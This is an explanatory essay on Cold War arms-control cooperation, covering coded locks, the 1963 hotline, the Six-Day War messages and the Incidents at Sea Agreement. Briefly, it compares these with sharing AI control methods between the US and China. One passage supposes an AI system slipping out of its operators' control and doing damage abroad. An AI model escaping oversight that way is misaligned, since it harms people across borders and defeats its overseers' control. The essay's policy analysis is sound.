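# Cold War precedents for adversaries cooperating on the control of dangerous weapons, and what they imply for sharing AI control methods

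## What was there for enemies to cooperate on?

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, most of them meant for use against the other. They also worked together, on a modest scale, to keep those weapons from starting a war by accident, through a misunderstanding, or because someone acted without orders. They set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow, agreed on rules for warships that met at sea, and promised to warn each other of nuclear mishaps. American officials let the Soviet side learn about coded locks, which keep a warhead from arming until someone enters the right code. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States also paid to secure and destroy Soviet weapons left in Russia and three other new states.

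The economist Thomas Schelling set out the reasoning behind such arrangements in *The Future of Arms Control* (1961). He argued that military preparations are not a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, so even potential enemies can find arrangements that leave both better off. He treated arms control as an extension of ordinary military strategy, with collaboration as another way to make war less likely, keep it limited if it came, and reduce the costs and risks of preparing for it. He wrote that the relation to a potential enemy was "still only dimly understood", and he was not sure that arsenals would shrink as a result of arms control.

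If a wiring fault had launched a Soviet missile, American leaders would have had half an hour at most to decide whether it was a malfunction or the start of an attack. If they guessed wrong and fired back, the two countries would have been in a war that neither government had chosen. The first victims would have been American, so Washington had a direct interest in the quality of Soviet wiring, and Moscow had the same interest in American wiring. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, its published text and history of a 1971 accord with Moscow, lists the possible triggers as technical malfunction, human failure, a misinterpreted incident and unauthorized action. It adds that even the most elaborate precautions could not rule them out.

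Danger could also spread through the systems each side used to watch the other. Satellites, radars and listening posts tracked the rival's forces and intercepted its commanders' communications, so commanders on one side soon learned when the other changed its alert level. Hayes (2021), in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) in Asia-Pacific*, recalls how two American analysts of the period described the American and Soviet command systems. Paul Bracken called them "tightly coupled", and Ash Carter, later US secretary of defense, wrote of a "gigantic interacting system". Because the systems were linked, poor control in one country endangered both.

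### Accident, unauthorized use and deliberate attack

Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, defines accidental use as an unintentional launch resulting from mishandling, poor design or some other unintended cause. The term also covers detonation without a launch, such as a bomb exploding when the aircraft carrying it crashes. In unauthorized use, the people who hold a weapon deliberately use it without permission from the political leadership. Arceneaux describes two ways this could happen. A commander may deliberately bypass the chain of command, or may fire without asking during a crisis because enemy troops are about to overrun the position. The second commander could be entirely loyal, which is one reason screening out disloyal people does not remove the danger.

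Accidents and unauthorized use call for different remedies. Engineers guard against accidents through the design of the weapon itself. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter on current American practice, describes a switch called a stronglink, which blocks electrical energy from the parts needed for detonation until it receives a specific pattern of long and short pulses. Lightning and static electricity are extremely unlikely to produce that pattern. A second component, the weaklink, fails early in a fire or crash, disabling the weapon before the stronglink can fail. American design rules allow a chance of premature nuclear detonation of no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million for each credible accident. These figures are design requirements, and nobody has observed enough accidents to confirm them as actual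 rates.

The measures against unauthorized use apply mainly to people and access. The Department of Defense screens everyone who works near the weapons, and its two-person rule requires at least two qualified people to be present during any access to one. The coded lock is another such measure. No one can give these measures a figure like one in a billion, because the chance that an officer will disobey can't be calculated from physics. In *Accidental War*, an early essay on the subject, Goldstein and Miller thought it impossible to quantify human error, mechanical failure or political misunderstanding, and proposed classifying the kinds of error instead.

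In a deliberate attack, by contrast, the legitimate government decides on war and gives a valid order, and the weapons work as designed. Safety switches and coded locks can't stop a leader who has the codes. Each superpower dealt with this danger mainly by deterrence, the threat of retaliation so destructive that attacking would make no sense, and later also by treaties that limited the number of weapons. The cooperation described here was possible in large part because neither side had to give up anything it relied on to deter the other.

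An attack can be deliberate and still result from a misunderstanding. A government that mistakes an exercise for an invasion, or a faulty radar reading for a salvo of missiles, may give a valid order because of a false belief. A lock on the weapons would not prevent that, but a timely message might. A hotline cannot stop a surprise attack that a government has decided to launch, but it can help the other government find out that an attack it fears is not happening. This explains why the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* lists surprise attack, along with accident and miscalculation, among the dangers that a hotline reduces. The *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, which the two countries signed in 1987, states the aim more narrowly, naming misinterpretation, miscalculation and accident.

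### Negative and positive control

People who run nuclear forces want assurance that a weapon will never be used without a valid order, which is called negative control, and that it will always work when such an order comes, which is called positive control. The Department of Defense combines the two by requiring that a weapon always detonate on its intended target when the president authorizes it, and never in any other circumstances. Researchers, following the political scientist Peter Feaver, call this the always/never problem.

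The two aims conflict. A lock that stops a rogue officer from firing a weapon may also stop a loyal one who has been ordered to fire, if an enemy strike destroys the command post that was to send the code. Removing the lock solves that problem but leaves the weapon open to a rogue officer again. Arceneaux describes a similar conflict in how leaders delegate authority. Leaders who delegate the power to fire in advance can answer an attack faster, but fewer people are then in a position to stop the weapon from being used. Requiring the leaders' approval at every step lowers the risk of unwanted use, but an enemy may then destroy the force, or the leaders themselves, before anyone can respond.

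Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3*, distinguishes nuclear forces by what happens when they lose contact with the leadership. A force that leans towards negative control will "fail safe", meaning it cannot fire without orders from above. A force that leans towards positive control will "fail deadly", because the people holding the weapons can still use them after the capital has been destroyed. Governments have struck different balances between the two, and a government may change its balance as a crisis deepens. Narang argues that every nuclear state at some stage gives its troops the technical ability to fire, so the useful thing to know about a state is when it does this. By his account, the United States did it early. Many of its short-range weapons in Europe had few negative controls until coded locks arrived in the 1960s, and submarine crews could fire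 their missiles even if they had lost contact with Washington. Narang adds that a coded lock only delays someone who holds the weapon, and that nobody has ever thought it could rule out use entirely.

The Soviet Union gained from better American negative control with no obvious disadvantage. Better American positive control had a drawback for the Soviets, because it made the weapons aimed at their cities more dependable. Hayes calls command systems a "force multiplier" for this reason, and criticizes the old assumption among analysts that more and better command equipment is good for everyone. But as Arceneaux points out, a state that doubts whether its command system would survive a first strike feels pressure to use its weapons early, before it loses the means to retaliate. An enemy with some confidence in its own positive control can wait, which is what its opponent would want in a false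 alarm. A single device or procedure often serves both kinds of control, so a government that wants to help a rival with one cannot always avoid helping with the other.

### What crossed the border

The precedents differ in many ways, but the simplest way to sort them is by what one side actually sent to the other.

The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated first on exchanging messages. In 1963 they agreed to set up a hotline between their heads of government. The State Department history reproduced in the Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* describes this as the first agreement between the two countries to recognize the dangers of modern nuclear weapons in a concrete way. According to the Arms Control Association, it followed from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which had brought them to the brink of nuclear war. Risk reduction centers in Washington and Moscow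 later handled routine notifications, while the hotline remained reserved for heads of government. A 1988 agreement required each country to announce its launches of long-range missiles. Earlier accords had covered only some of these launches, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*. The hotline outlasted the Soviet Union, and Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* lists it as still in force in January 2020.

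The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 set rules of conduct for American and Soviet naval officers when their ships and aircraft met. The two countries had to share only an understanding of what each navy would and would not do.

The 1971 agreement consists mostly of promises. Each government promised to maintain its own safeguards against accidental and unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, to improve them as it saw fit, and to notify the other immediately of certain kinds of nuclear incident.

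The United States shared ideas and know-how with the Soviet Union when it told Soviet officials the principle behind coded locks for warheads. Such sharing carries a risk that messages and promises do not, because an engineer who explains how to lock a warhead may also reveal how the warhead works.

Cooperation through money and equipment came last. From 1991 onwards, the United States paid to secure and dismantle the former Soviet Union's weapons under the Cooperative Threat Reduction program, usually called Nunn-Lugar after the two senators who sponsored it. The program also addressed new dangers, because after the Soviet Union broke up, American officials worried about theft and about who would end up with the warheads.

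Diplomats call some of these arrangements confidence-building measures, which lower the risk of misunderstanding between rivals without limiting their arsenals. The hotline, the naval rules and the notification duties of 1971 and 1988 fit that description. The term is still in everyday use. When India and China agreed on a hotline in 2010, the Indian foreign secretary, Nirupama Rao, called it an important confidence-building measure because it opened a direct channel between the two leaders. Coded locks fit less well because they change the weapon but not the other side's understanding of events. Nunn-Lugar does not fit at all because it paid for the destruction of missiles, bombers and submarines.

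| Date | Event | What crossed the border |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Schelling describes arms control as collaboration with potential enemies | – |
| 1962 | Cuban missile crisis; an American official speaks publicly about coded locks | Ideas |
| 1963 | Washington and Moscow agree on the hotline in June and start using it in August | Messages |
| 1971 | Agreement on accidental and unauthorized use; the two sides also agree to add satellite circuits to the hotline | Promises, messages |
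| 1972 | Incidents at Sea Agreement | Rules of conduct |
| 1984 | Agreement to add facsimile transmission to the hotline | Messages |
| 1987 | Agreement on Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which open the following year | Messages |
| 1988 | Agreement on notifying launches of long-range missiles | Messages |
| 1991 | US Congress creates the Nunn-Lugar program; the Soviet Union dissolves | Money and equipment |
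| 2013 | The original Nunn-Lugar agreement with Russia expires, and a narrower arrangement replaces it | Money and equipment |
| 2014 | Russia tells the United States that it will end most joint work on nuclear security in Russia | – |

### Why people now compare this with AI

AI controllability methods are techniques that let the people in charge of an AI system direct, check, limit and stop what it does. They include testing how a system behaves before release, monitoring its actions while it works, restricting the computers and accounts it can reach, and shutting it down reliably. Rival states, above all the United States and China, are building powerful AI systems at the same time, and a system that slipped out of its operators' control in one country could do damage in another. As with a stray nuclear missile, this gives each government some reason to care how well the other controls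 its own systems. The United States and China have begun to discuss an incident channel, an agreed line through which one government warns the other of a serious accident or loss of control. Sharing the control methods themselves would go further, and would be more like sharing the coded lock for nuclear weapons than setting up a hotline. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) studies this kind of transfer in the nuclear case, where one nuclear state helps another with safety and security technology.

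## How did the 1963 hotline work, and did it help in crises?

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a message between Moscow and Washington could take half a day to arrive. On October 26, a messenger brought a letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. The embassy's cable with the translation is marked 7 p.m. (*Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*, 1962). The letter ran to 3,000 words and proposed a settlement. Washington needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode it, according to *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012), a technical history of the line. By the time the White House had written a reply, Moscow had sent a second, tougher message. Pressed for time, both leaders communicated through the news media.

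In 1958, four years before the Cuban missile crisis, Thomas Schelling and Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, suggested to American officials that they set up a direct line to Moscow (Simon and Simon 2017, *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*). The United States formally proposed a link in April 1962, but Kennedy still sounded unconvinced that July. He told reporters that the trouble between the two countries was a difference of viewpoint and that communications were not the problem at present, according to Realtime1960s' *President Kennedy Wants No Direct Telephone Line to Khrushchev*.

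The Soviet Union also favored better communications, but only as part of its plan for general disarmament. In December 1962 American negotiators proposed several measures against accidental war, including the link, and said that the two sides could adopt them together or one at a time, according to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists' website. Six months later the two governments agreed on the link alone.

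### What the two governments built

Negotiators signed the memorandum in Geneva on June 20, 1963. Each government was responsible for keeping the line running on its own territory and delivering messages promptly to its head of government. A technical annex, reproduced in Aerospace Corporation's *Memorandum of Understanding*, covered the remaining details.

The main circuit was a telegraph cable running from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier, Morocco, carried the operators' service messages and took over if the cable failed. The backup was needed, because a Danish bulldozer driver once cut the cable near Copenhagen and a Finnish farmer once plowed it up.

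Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, and the receiving side translated. Each side therefore needed machines with the other's alphabet, so each gave the other four sets of teleprinters, which print text typed at the far end of the line. The equipment came with tools, manuals and a year's supply of spare parts, all free of charge. The Soviet Union paid to lease the cable between Moscow and Helsinki, the United States paid for the part between Washington and London, and they split the cost of the section between London and Helsinki.

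The two governments also had to encrypt the messages without showing each other their own secret ciphers. They used a Norwegian machine that anyone could buy for about $1,000. It combined each message with an equally long tape of random characters. For each binary digit, the machine sent a 0 if the message and tape matched and a 1 if they differed. If *m* is the message and *k* the tape, the machine sent *m* ⊕ *k*, and an identical tape at the other end recovered the message, because (*m* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ *k* = *m*. Nobody can break this method as long as the tape is truly random and never used twice. The secrecy depended entirely on the tapes, so both sides could safely know how the machine worked. Each government made the tapes for its own outgoing messages and passed copies to the other side through the embassies.

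The line opened on August 30, 1963, and operators have tested it ever since. Washington sends a test message every even hour and Moscow every odd hour. The messages are usually poems, short stories or other texts with no political content.

### Why text, and why an enemy first

The United States originally proposed a telephone link. Simon and Simon write that officials chose text because a hasty decision, an outburst of temper, a clumsy phrase or a bad translation in a live conversation could make war more likely. A leader who reads a message has time to think before answering. Technology also favored text, because engineers in the 1960s could hardly encrypt speech well enough for heads of government, and the better methods of the 1970s were national secrets that neither side would share.

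Text also suited a government that made decisions by committee. Simon and Simon think it safe to assume that the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling body, discussed most or all of the messages that Moscow sent in 1967. Such discussion would hardly have been possible while the premier was on the telephone.

In its 1964 election platform, the Republican Party (1964) accused the Democratic administration of alienating allies by opening a hotline "with a sworn enemy rather than with a proven friend". But when a member of Parliament asked in December 1963 about extending the line to London, the British prime minister replied that he already had effective direct communications with President Johnson, according to Hansard (1963), the official record of Parliament. Friendly governments already had fast ways to reach the White House, which Moscow lacked. Simon and Simon raise a better reason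 for allies to worry, which is that smaller countries may have no chance to be heard when two superpowers settle their fate within hours.

### The Six-Day War

Several histories report that the United States first used the line on the day of Kennedy's assassination in November 1963. The *Editorial Note* by the State Department's historians instead dates the first substantive message to June 5, 1967. Israel went to war with Egypt, Syria and Jordan that morning, and at 7:59 a.m. Washington received a message from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who wanted the fighting to stop and asked the United States to use its influence with Israel.

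Kosygin and President Johnson exchanged 19 messages in six days, and the Americans also used the line to resend a telegram between the foreign ministers. The leaders exchanged two messages on June 5, four on June 6, two on June 7, five on June 8, none on June 9 and six on June 10. No message exceeded 500 words. The Soviet messages averaged 99 words and the American ones 167.

The first exchange was awkward. Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense, discovered that the line ended in the Pentagon and had technicians connect it to the White House. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, recalled that Johnson's first reply addressed the premier as "Comrade Kosygin", apparently because the American operators had asked their Soviet counterparts how to address him. The Soviets wondered whether the president was making fun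 of them.

On June 6 Johnson proposed a cease-fire and a withdrawal of troops. Kosygin did not answer for more than eight hours, and during that time the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations, Nikolai Fedorenko, agreed to a cease-fire without withdrawal. Thompson believed that Fedorenko had accepted a text Kosygin no longer wanted, and that the United States would probably have settled for the version with withdrawal, which was better for the Arab states. According to Simon and Simon, however, Moscow had authorized Fedorenko to accept a simple cease-fire if he could get nothing better. Either way, the Soviet government could not instruct its own diplomats as fast as the two leaders could write to each other.

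Johnson also complained that day about Soviet press reports that American aircraft were taking part in the war. American diplomats had made the same complaint through ordinary channels with little result. This time Moscow asked its ships in the Mediterranean whether the reports were true, learned that they were false, and dropped the accusation from its media. Kosygin never told Johnson about the inquiry, so American officials kept rebutting the accusation after Moscow had stopped making it.

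On June 8 Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, and Johnson sent aircraft to the scene. He told Kosygin where they were going and why, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake the flight for an American entry into the war. Kosygin passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so. Thompson thought this was the right way to use the line and said it made a big impression on the Russians.

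The most dangerous exchange came two days later, when Israeli troops were advancing in Syria. Kosygin wrote that unless Israel stopped within hours, the Soviet Union would take the necessary steps, "including military". Thompson checked the Russian text to confirm that the words were there. CIA director Richard Helms, who was at the meeting in the White House Situation Room, told White House aide Harold Saunders that he had never heard people speak so quietly in a meeting of that kind, according to Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record*. Johnson ordered the Sixth Fleet to turn towards the eastern Mediterranean, and his advisers knew that Soviet submarines were following the fleet and would report the change of course at once. His messages to Kosygin stayed calm and made no threats. American officials meanwhile pressed Israel to stop, and the crisis eased when televised proceedings of the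 Security Council showed that Israel had accepted a cease-fire.

### Did it change decisions?

McNamara and Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, both credited the hotline with keeping the 1967 war from becoming a clash between the superpowers, according to the writer Peter Osnos. Johnson told Kosygin two weeks after the war that their messages had eased the situation. These men had good reason to speak well of their own crisis management, and the messages only partly support their claims.

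The clearest case of the hotline helping is the Soviet press campaign, which continued after Johnson complained through diplomats but stopped after he made the same complaint on the line. The *Liberty* message probably prevented a misunderstanding, although Johnson's government also informed Moscow through the embassies, and nobody can know what Soviet commanders would have done without the warning. On June 10, Moscow sent a threat over the line and Washington replied calmly. The danger ended when the fighting in Syria stopped, and the United States pressed Israel through ordinary diplomacy. But the exchange let Johnson show restraint directly while using his fleet to show resolve.

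Simon and Simon argue that Soviet officials drafted the first message before the war began and may have meant it to buy time for the Arab armies. The message made no urgent point and mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had been fighting for hours. Kosygin had also inspected the equipment beforehand and remarked that he might need it soon. This evidence is circumstantial, and Simon and Simon concede that Soviet leaders may not have known how far the war had spread. There is stronger support for their broader conclusion that Moscow treated the line as one diplomatic tool among many, used it to threaten as well as to reassure, and sent nothing over it during the three weeks of rising tension before June 5.

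They also point out a drawback of speed. On June 10 Moscow told a KGB officer in Washington to find out informally, over lunch with an American diplomat, how the United States would react if Soviet forces intervened, but the lunch took place too late to affect anything. If the written exchange had gone badly that morning, Soviet leaders would have had to decide whether to intervene without knowing the answer.

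The hotline of 1967 was too slow for a missile alarm. President Johnson approved one message at 7:45 p.m. on June 6 and the operators sent it at 8:23, according to the notes printed with *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* (1967). Transmission took only minutes, but drafting, approval and translation could use up the half hour in which a president would have had to judge whether an attack was real. Apparently nobody used the hotline on November 9, 1979, when American warning systems falsely showed a full-scale Soviet strike, or in November 1983, when a NATO exercise called Able Archer alarmed the Soviet leadership.

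Much less is known about later messages, because only the 1967 texts are readily available to scholars. Simon and Simon count 11 Cold War episodes in which one side or the other used the line. President Nixon used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, and President Carter used it in 1979 after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* (2013). American forces still went on high alert in 1973, and Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan for another nine years. The invasion was deliberate policy, so there was no misunderstanding for a message to correct.

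### Later equipment and the risk reduction centers

The two governments agreed in 1971 to add two satellite circuits, one American and one Soviet, partly because they doubted the original line would survive an emergency. A companion agreement on nuclear accidents made the hotline the main channel for urgent messages. The satellites entered service in January 1978, and the cable stayed on as a backup. Fax machines, added in the mid-1980s, allowed leaders to send maps and charts and could transmit a page in seconds, while the old teleprinters printed 66 words a minute. Since January 2008 the line has been a dedicated computer network with email for the leaders' messages and chat for the operators. The presidents hold their scheduled telephone calls on a separate voice link.

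The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened in 1988, exchange the notifications that arms control and confidence-building agreements require. According to the Arms Control Association, they use equipment similar to the hotline's but are separate from it. Governments can therefore send routine notices without involving their leaders, and hotline messages remain significant.

Outsiders know little about the condition of the hotline in 2025 and 2026. Under a 1985 presidential directive, only the president may reveal that it has been used. The last clear public signs date from November 2024, when the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that the secure line between the presidents existed but was not in use. The same week, Russia warned the United States through the risk reduction centers shortly before it fired a new type of missile at Ukraine, so this lower-level channel still worked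 during the worst period in relations since the Cold War.

### Why calls to Beijing went unanswered

The United States and China opened a line between their leaders in June 1998, and their defense ministries added a telephone link in 2008. On April 1, 2001, a US Navy surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on the island, where China held the 24 crew members for 11 days. American officials complained that senior Chinese officials would not take their calls in the first hours, and the two presidents did not speak while China held the crew. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country. The US defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but China refused. Its defense ministry said the American action had not created a proper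 atmosphere for dialogue.

In 2023 refusing the call was a way to protest, and neither government blamed the equipment. Other governments have also refused calls in protest. North Korea stopped answering its lines to South Korea in February 2016, after the South closed a jointly run industrial zone, and did not answer again until January 2018. Practice may matter too. China and South Korea set up lines between their navies and air forces in 2008, but reportedly used them only a handful of times and never tried them in a simulated crisis.

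An official who answers a telephone also has to say something before the leadership has decided what to say, which is risky in a system that punishes officials for speaking out of turn. The Soviet Union had the same problem, but the hotline carried text, so its leaders could read a message, discuss it and reply hours later. When Kosygin took more than eight hours to reply on June 6, nobody in Washington took the delay as a refusal to talk. This is an argument for using text in the AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing began discussing in 2026.

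A text link would not have been enough in 2001 or 2023, because China had little to lose by waiting. By the time the Americans called, the plane was on the ground in Hainan in the first case and the balloon was in the sea in the second, so waiting a few days put no Chinese forces at risk. Kosygin wrote on June 10, 1967, because Israeli troops were advancing into Syria, and within hours it might have been too late to save his ally.

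## Why did the Incidents at Sea Agreement last?

During the Six-Day War in June 1967, President Johnson could use the hotline to tell Moscow where American aircraft were going and why. The captains of the American and Soviet warships following one another around the Mediterranean had no comparable way to explain their movements. They had flags, lamps and radios, but few agreed signals for naval operations, and some were deliberately getting in each other's way.

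Throughout the 1960s, American and Soviet pilots flew low over each other's ships, captains bumped rival vessels off course, and crews rehearsed attacks on each other. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article, David Winkler, a US Navy historian who wrote a history of these encounters, traces them to the Soviet naval buildup that Admiral Sergei Gorshkov directed after the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet fleet, which had mostly guarded its own coast, began following American aircraft carriers across the oceans.

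One of the worst confrontations took place in the Sea of Japan in May 1967. Soviet warships tried to disrupt flights from the carrier USS *Hornet*, which had to hold a steady course into the wind while operating aircraft. The destroyer USS *Walker* moved between them and collided with a Soviet ship, and a second Soviet ship hit the *Walker* the next day. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) dates this confrontation a year too late, to May 1968. On May 25, 1968, a Soviet Tu-16 bomber made several close passes by another carrier, the USS *Essex*, in the Norwegian Sea, then crashed on its next attempt, killing everyone aboard. Soviet commanders may at first have had little more than American assurances that nobody had shot it down.

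The United States had already proposed talks that spring, and Moscow accepted in November 1970. Delegations met in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington the following May. Gorshkov and John Warner, the US secretary of the navy, signed the agreement on May 25, 1972, during President Nixon's summit in Moscow.

### The agreement, article by article

Article I defines the ships and aircraft the agreement covers, including naval auxiliaries such as supply ships. Article II requires captains to observe the Rules of the Road, the international regulations for preventing collisions. Those rules are designed for ships that want to pass each other without trouble, and they contain little about a ship that follows another to watch it.

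Article III fills that gap. Ships operating close together must stay well clear of each other, and a ship near a formation (a group of vessels moving together) must not hinder its maneuvers. Surveillance ships must stay far enough away to avoid the risk of collision and must watch other ships without "embarrassing or endangering" them (quoted in Raynova, 2016, *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*). Captains must also keep out of the way of a ship that is launching aircraft or refueling at sea, since it cannot turn freely. The article also bans simulated attacks. Crews may not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, launch objects towards them, or shine searchlights at their bridges.

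Article IV applies similar rules to pilots, who may not simulate attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them. Under Article V, ships must signal before they launch or land aircraft, and aircraft should show lights in the dark. Under Article VI, each navy broadcasts a warning, normally three to five days ahead, of any activity that could endanger ships or aircraft, such as a missile test.

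Under Article VII, the two navies exchange information about collisions and other incidents through their naval attachés, the officers who represent each navy at its embassy in the other capital. Article VIII renews the agreement automatically every three years unless one government gives notice that it is leaving. Article IX requires a yearly meeting to review how the agreement is working. Article X set up a committee to study whether ships and aircraft should keep fixed distances from each other.

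In 1974 the two navies added their own code of signals, which officers can exchange by flag or lamp without sharing a language. The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction to American commanders, prints the full table. A ship that sends "RT9" followed by a 6 is about to cross behind the other at a distance of 600 meters. "UY10" means that the crew is testing its guns, which a nervous observer could mistake for preparation to fire. Even during the test, the crew may not point the guns at the other ship. "ZL3" means that the crew has received a signal but has not understood it.

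At the first yearly review, in May 1973, the delegations negotiated a protocol in which each side promised not to simulate attacks on the other's nonmilitary ships. The protocol protects merchant and fishing vessels from warships but requires no specific action from the merchant and fishing crews.

### What the negotiators left out

The agreement covers submarines only on the surface. The United States insisted on leaving out rules for encounters between submarines, according to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. Submarines depend on stealth, and any rule for such encounters would require each submarine to reveal its presence. The agreement therefore did not cover some of the most dangerous encounters of the Cold War.

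Soviet negotiators wanted a fixed minimum distance, but the Americans did not, and the two sides never agreed on one. A number would have made violations easier to prove, but it would have kept American ships and aircraft farther from the Soviet vessels they were trying to study. The agreement instead requires ships to stay "well clear", which leaves the captain to judge the distance based on speed, weather and what the other ship is doing. The two sides could still argue afterwards about whether a ship had complied, which is one reason the yearly meeting mattered.

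The agreement applies only outside territorial waters, and it doesn't limit where ships may sail on the high seas.

### Did incidents fall because of it?

Pedrozo writes that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. He takes the figures from a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American rear admiral, and does not say who counted the incidents or how they were defined. Such counts depend heavily on the definition. According to Bogart's review, *Incidents at Sea*, Winkler's book lists some 250 adversarial encounters from 1945 to 2016. At 100 incidents a year, there would be that many in two and a half years, so Winkler must have been counting something more serious.

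The evidence that incidents declined is stronger than the evidence for how much. Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*, says that they dropped substantially in the agreement's first decade but gives no figures. FAS reports that John Lehman, President Reagan's navy secretary, said in 1985 that their frequency was "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s". Lehman wanted a much larger fleet to confront the Soviet Union, so he had no obvious political reason to overstate the success of an agreement with Moscow.

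Improving relations between the two governments in 1972 probably don't fully explain the navies' better behavior, because relations were bad again by 1980 and Lehman's remark dates from several years after that. Pedrozo also reports no serious incidents between American and Soviet warships during the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, when nearly 150 of them crowded into the eastern Mediterranean.

Individual complaints are better evidence of cause than yearly totals, because we can see what happened after each one. Lehman told reporters in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, American officers raised it at the next yearly meeting "and those practices stopped". The Soviets objected to how American fighters closed in on their bombers, and the US Navy changed its procedures. These accounts come from American officials who worked with the agreement and may have remembered the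 successes best. Still, the accounts describe changes on both sides after specific requests, which a general improvement in relations would not explain.

### The meetings in bad years

In April 1980, four months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the USS *Harlan County* was watching Soviet antisubmarine exercises in the Barents Sea. The United States counted six Soviet violations in eight days, and two more incidents followed. The next annual review was due in Moscow on May 12. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, considered postponing it, and Vice Admiral Sylvester Foley recommended that the Pentagon let him postpone it if he wished.

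*We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) recounts that the Pentagon did not approve a delay to the review. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued that Moscow could treat a postponement as a breach and demand new negotiations. He also pointed out that the review existed to deal with violations, so a run of them was a reason to hold it. The Americans went to Moscow but declined the lavish entertainment outside the capital. Their hosts were somewhat offended and kept saying that it was not the Soviet Navy that had invaded Afghanistan.

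The agreement faced a harder test in September 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner near Sakhalin. Soviet ships harassed American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. Foley, who by then commanded the US Pacific Fleet, recalled that the Americans told the Soviets to stop if the agreement meant anything, "and they did". According to Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth, the Soviet delegation made a special effort to restore confidence at the 1984 review.

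### Testing the usual explanations

The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones titled a 1985 article on the agreement "A Quiet Success for Arms Control." Writers on the subject usually attribute that success to the professionalism of naval officers, the lack of publicity, the two sides' similar interests and the fact that the agreement needed no inspectors.

Professional respect helped the agreement last, but professionalism cannot explain why officers stopped ramming and buzzing each other, because those who did it in the 1960s were professionals too. Before the 1973 review, Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel ordered the American delegation not to look for secrets and to accept that the Russians could be right. When an airline lost the Soviet delegation's luggage, Weinel told its leader, Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev, that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev went around Washington praising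 Weinel's honesty.

Captain Edward Melanson, who served on the American delegation, thought the Soviet Navy had its own reason to protect the agreement. The Americans saw it as a technical arrangement, but Soviet admirals saw it as a direct relationship with the US Navy that set their service apart from the rest of the Soviet armed forces. They would have lost that status if the talks had collapsed. This motive fits their behavior in 1980 and 1984 better than goodwill does.

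Low publicity let each side admit mistakes. The US Navy tells its officers that exchanges with the attaché are not diplomatic protests, and it sends formal protests through diplomats. A captain could therefore be wrong without his government having to defend him in public. The process was not entirely secret, however. The navy secretary discussed the reviews at a news conference, and under American rules the details of an incident normally do not merit secrecy.

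Each side could verify the agreement without inspectors, because violations happened in front of the crews they endangered. The US Navy asks crews for a chronology, a chart and, most importantly, narrated video with part of their own ship in the foreground to show the distance. Crews have 15 working days to send the full report, which the delegations then discuss at the review. If a promise covered conduct inside a closed building, the other side would not be there to witness violations.

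Similar interests are the strongest explanation for why the agreement lasted. Both navies sailed all over the world and wanted the freedom to do so, and each could respond in kind to whatever the other did. By 1970 the Soviet Union had 25 cruisers to the American nine and could put more than 200 ships to sea for a single exercise. With a fleet that size, its captains now had as much to lose from reckless behavior as the Americans did.

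### The Black Sea, 1988

The two governments had different interests in Soviet coastal waters. International law gives foreign ships a right of innocent passage, which lets them cross a country's territorial sea as long as they don't threaten that country. The United States held that warships had this right everywhere. Soviet rules confined foreign warships to a few designated routes, none of them in the Black Sea.

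On February 12, 1988, the cruiser USS *Yorktown* and the destroyer USS *Caron* entered Soviet territorial waters off Crimea to assert the American view that warships had a right to pass through them. Soviet ships warned by radio that they would strike the American ships if they did not leave, and then deliberately bumped both. The damage was minor and nobody died. The bumping looked much like the maneuvers of the 1960s that both navies had promised to stop 16 years earlier.

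The 1972 agreement did not apply, because the collisions happened inside territorial waters. Its rules also help only when both captains want to avoid a collision, and the Soviet captains were following orders to collide. More signals or a fixed distance between ships would not have prevented the collisions, because the governments disagreed about whether the American ships had any right to be there.

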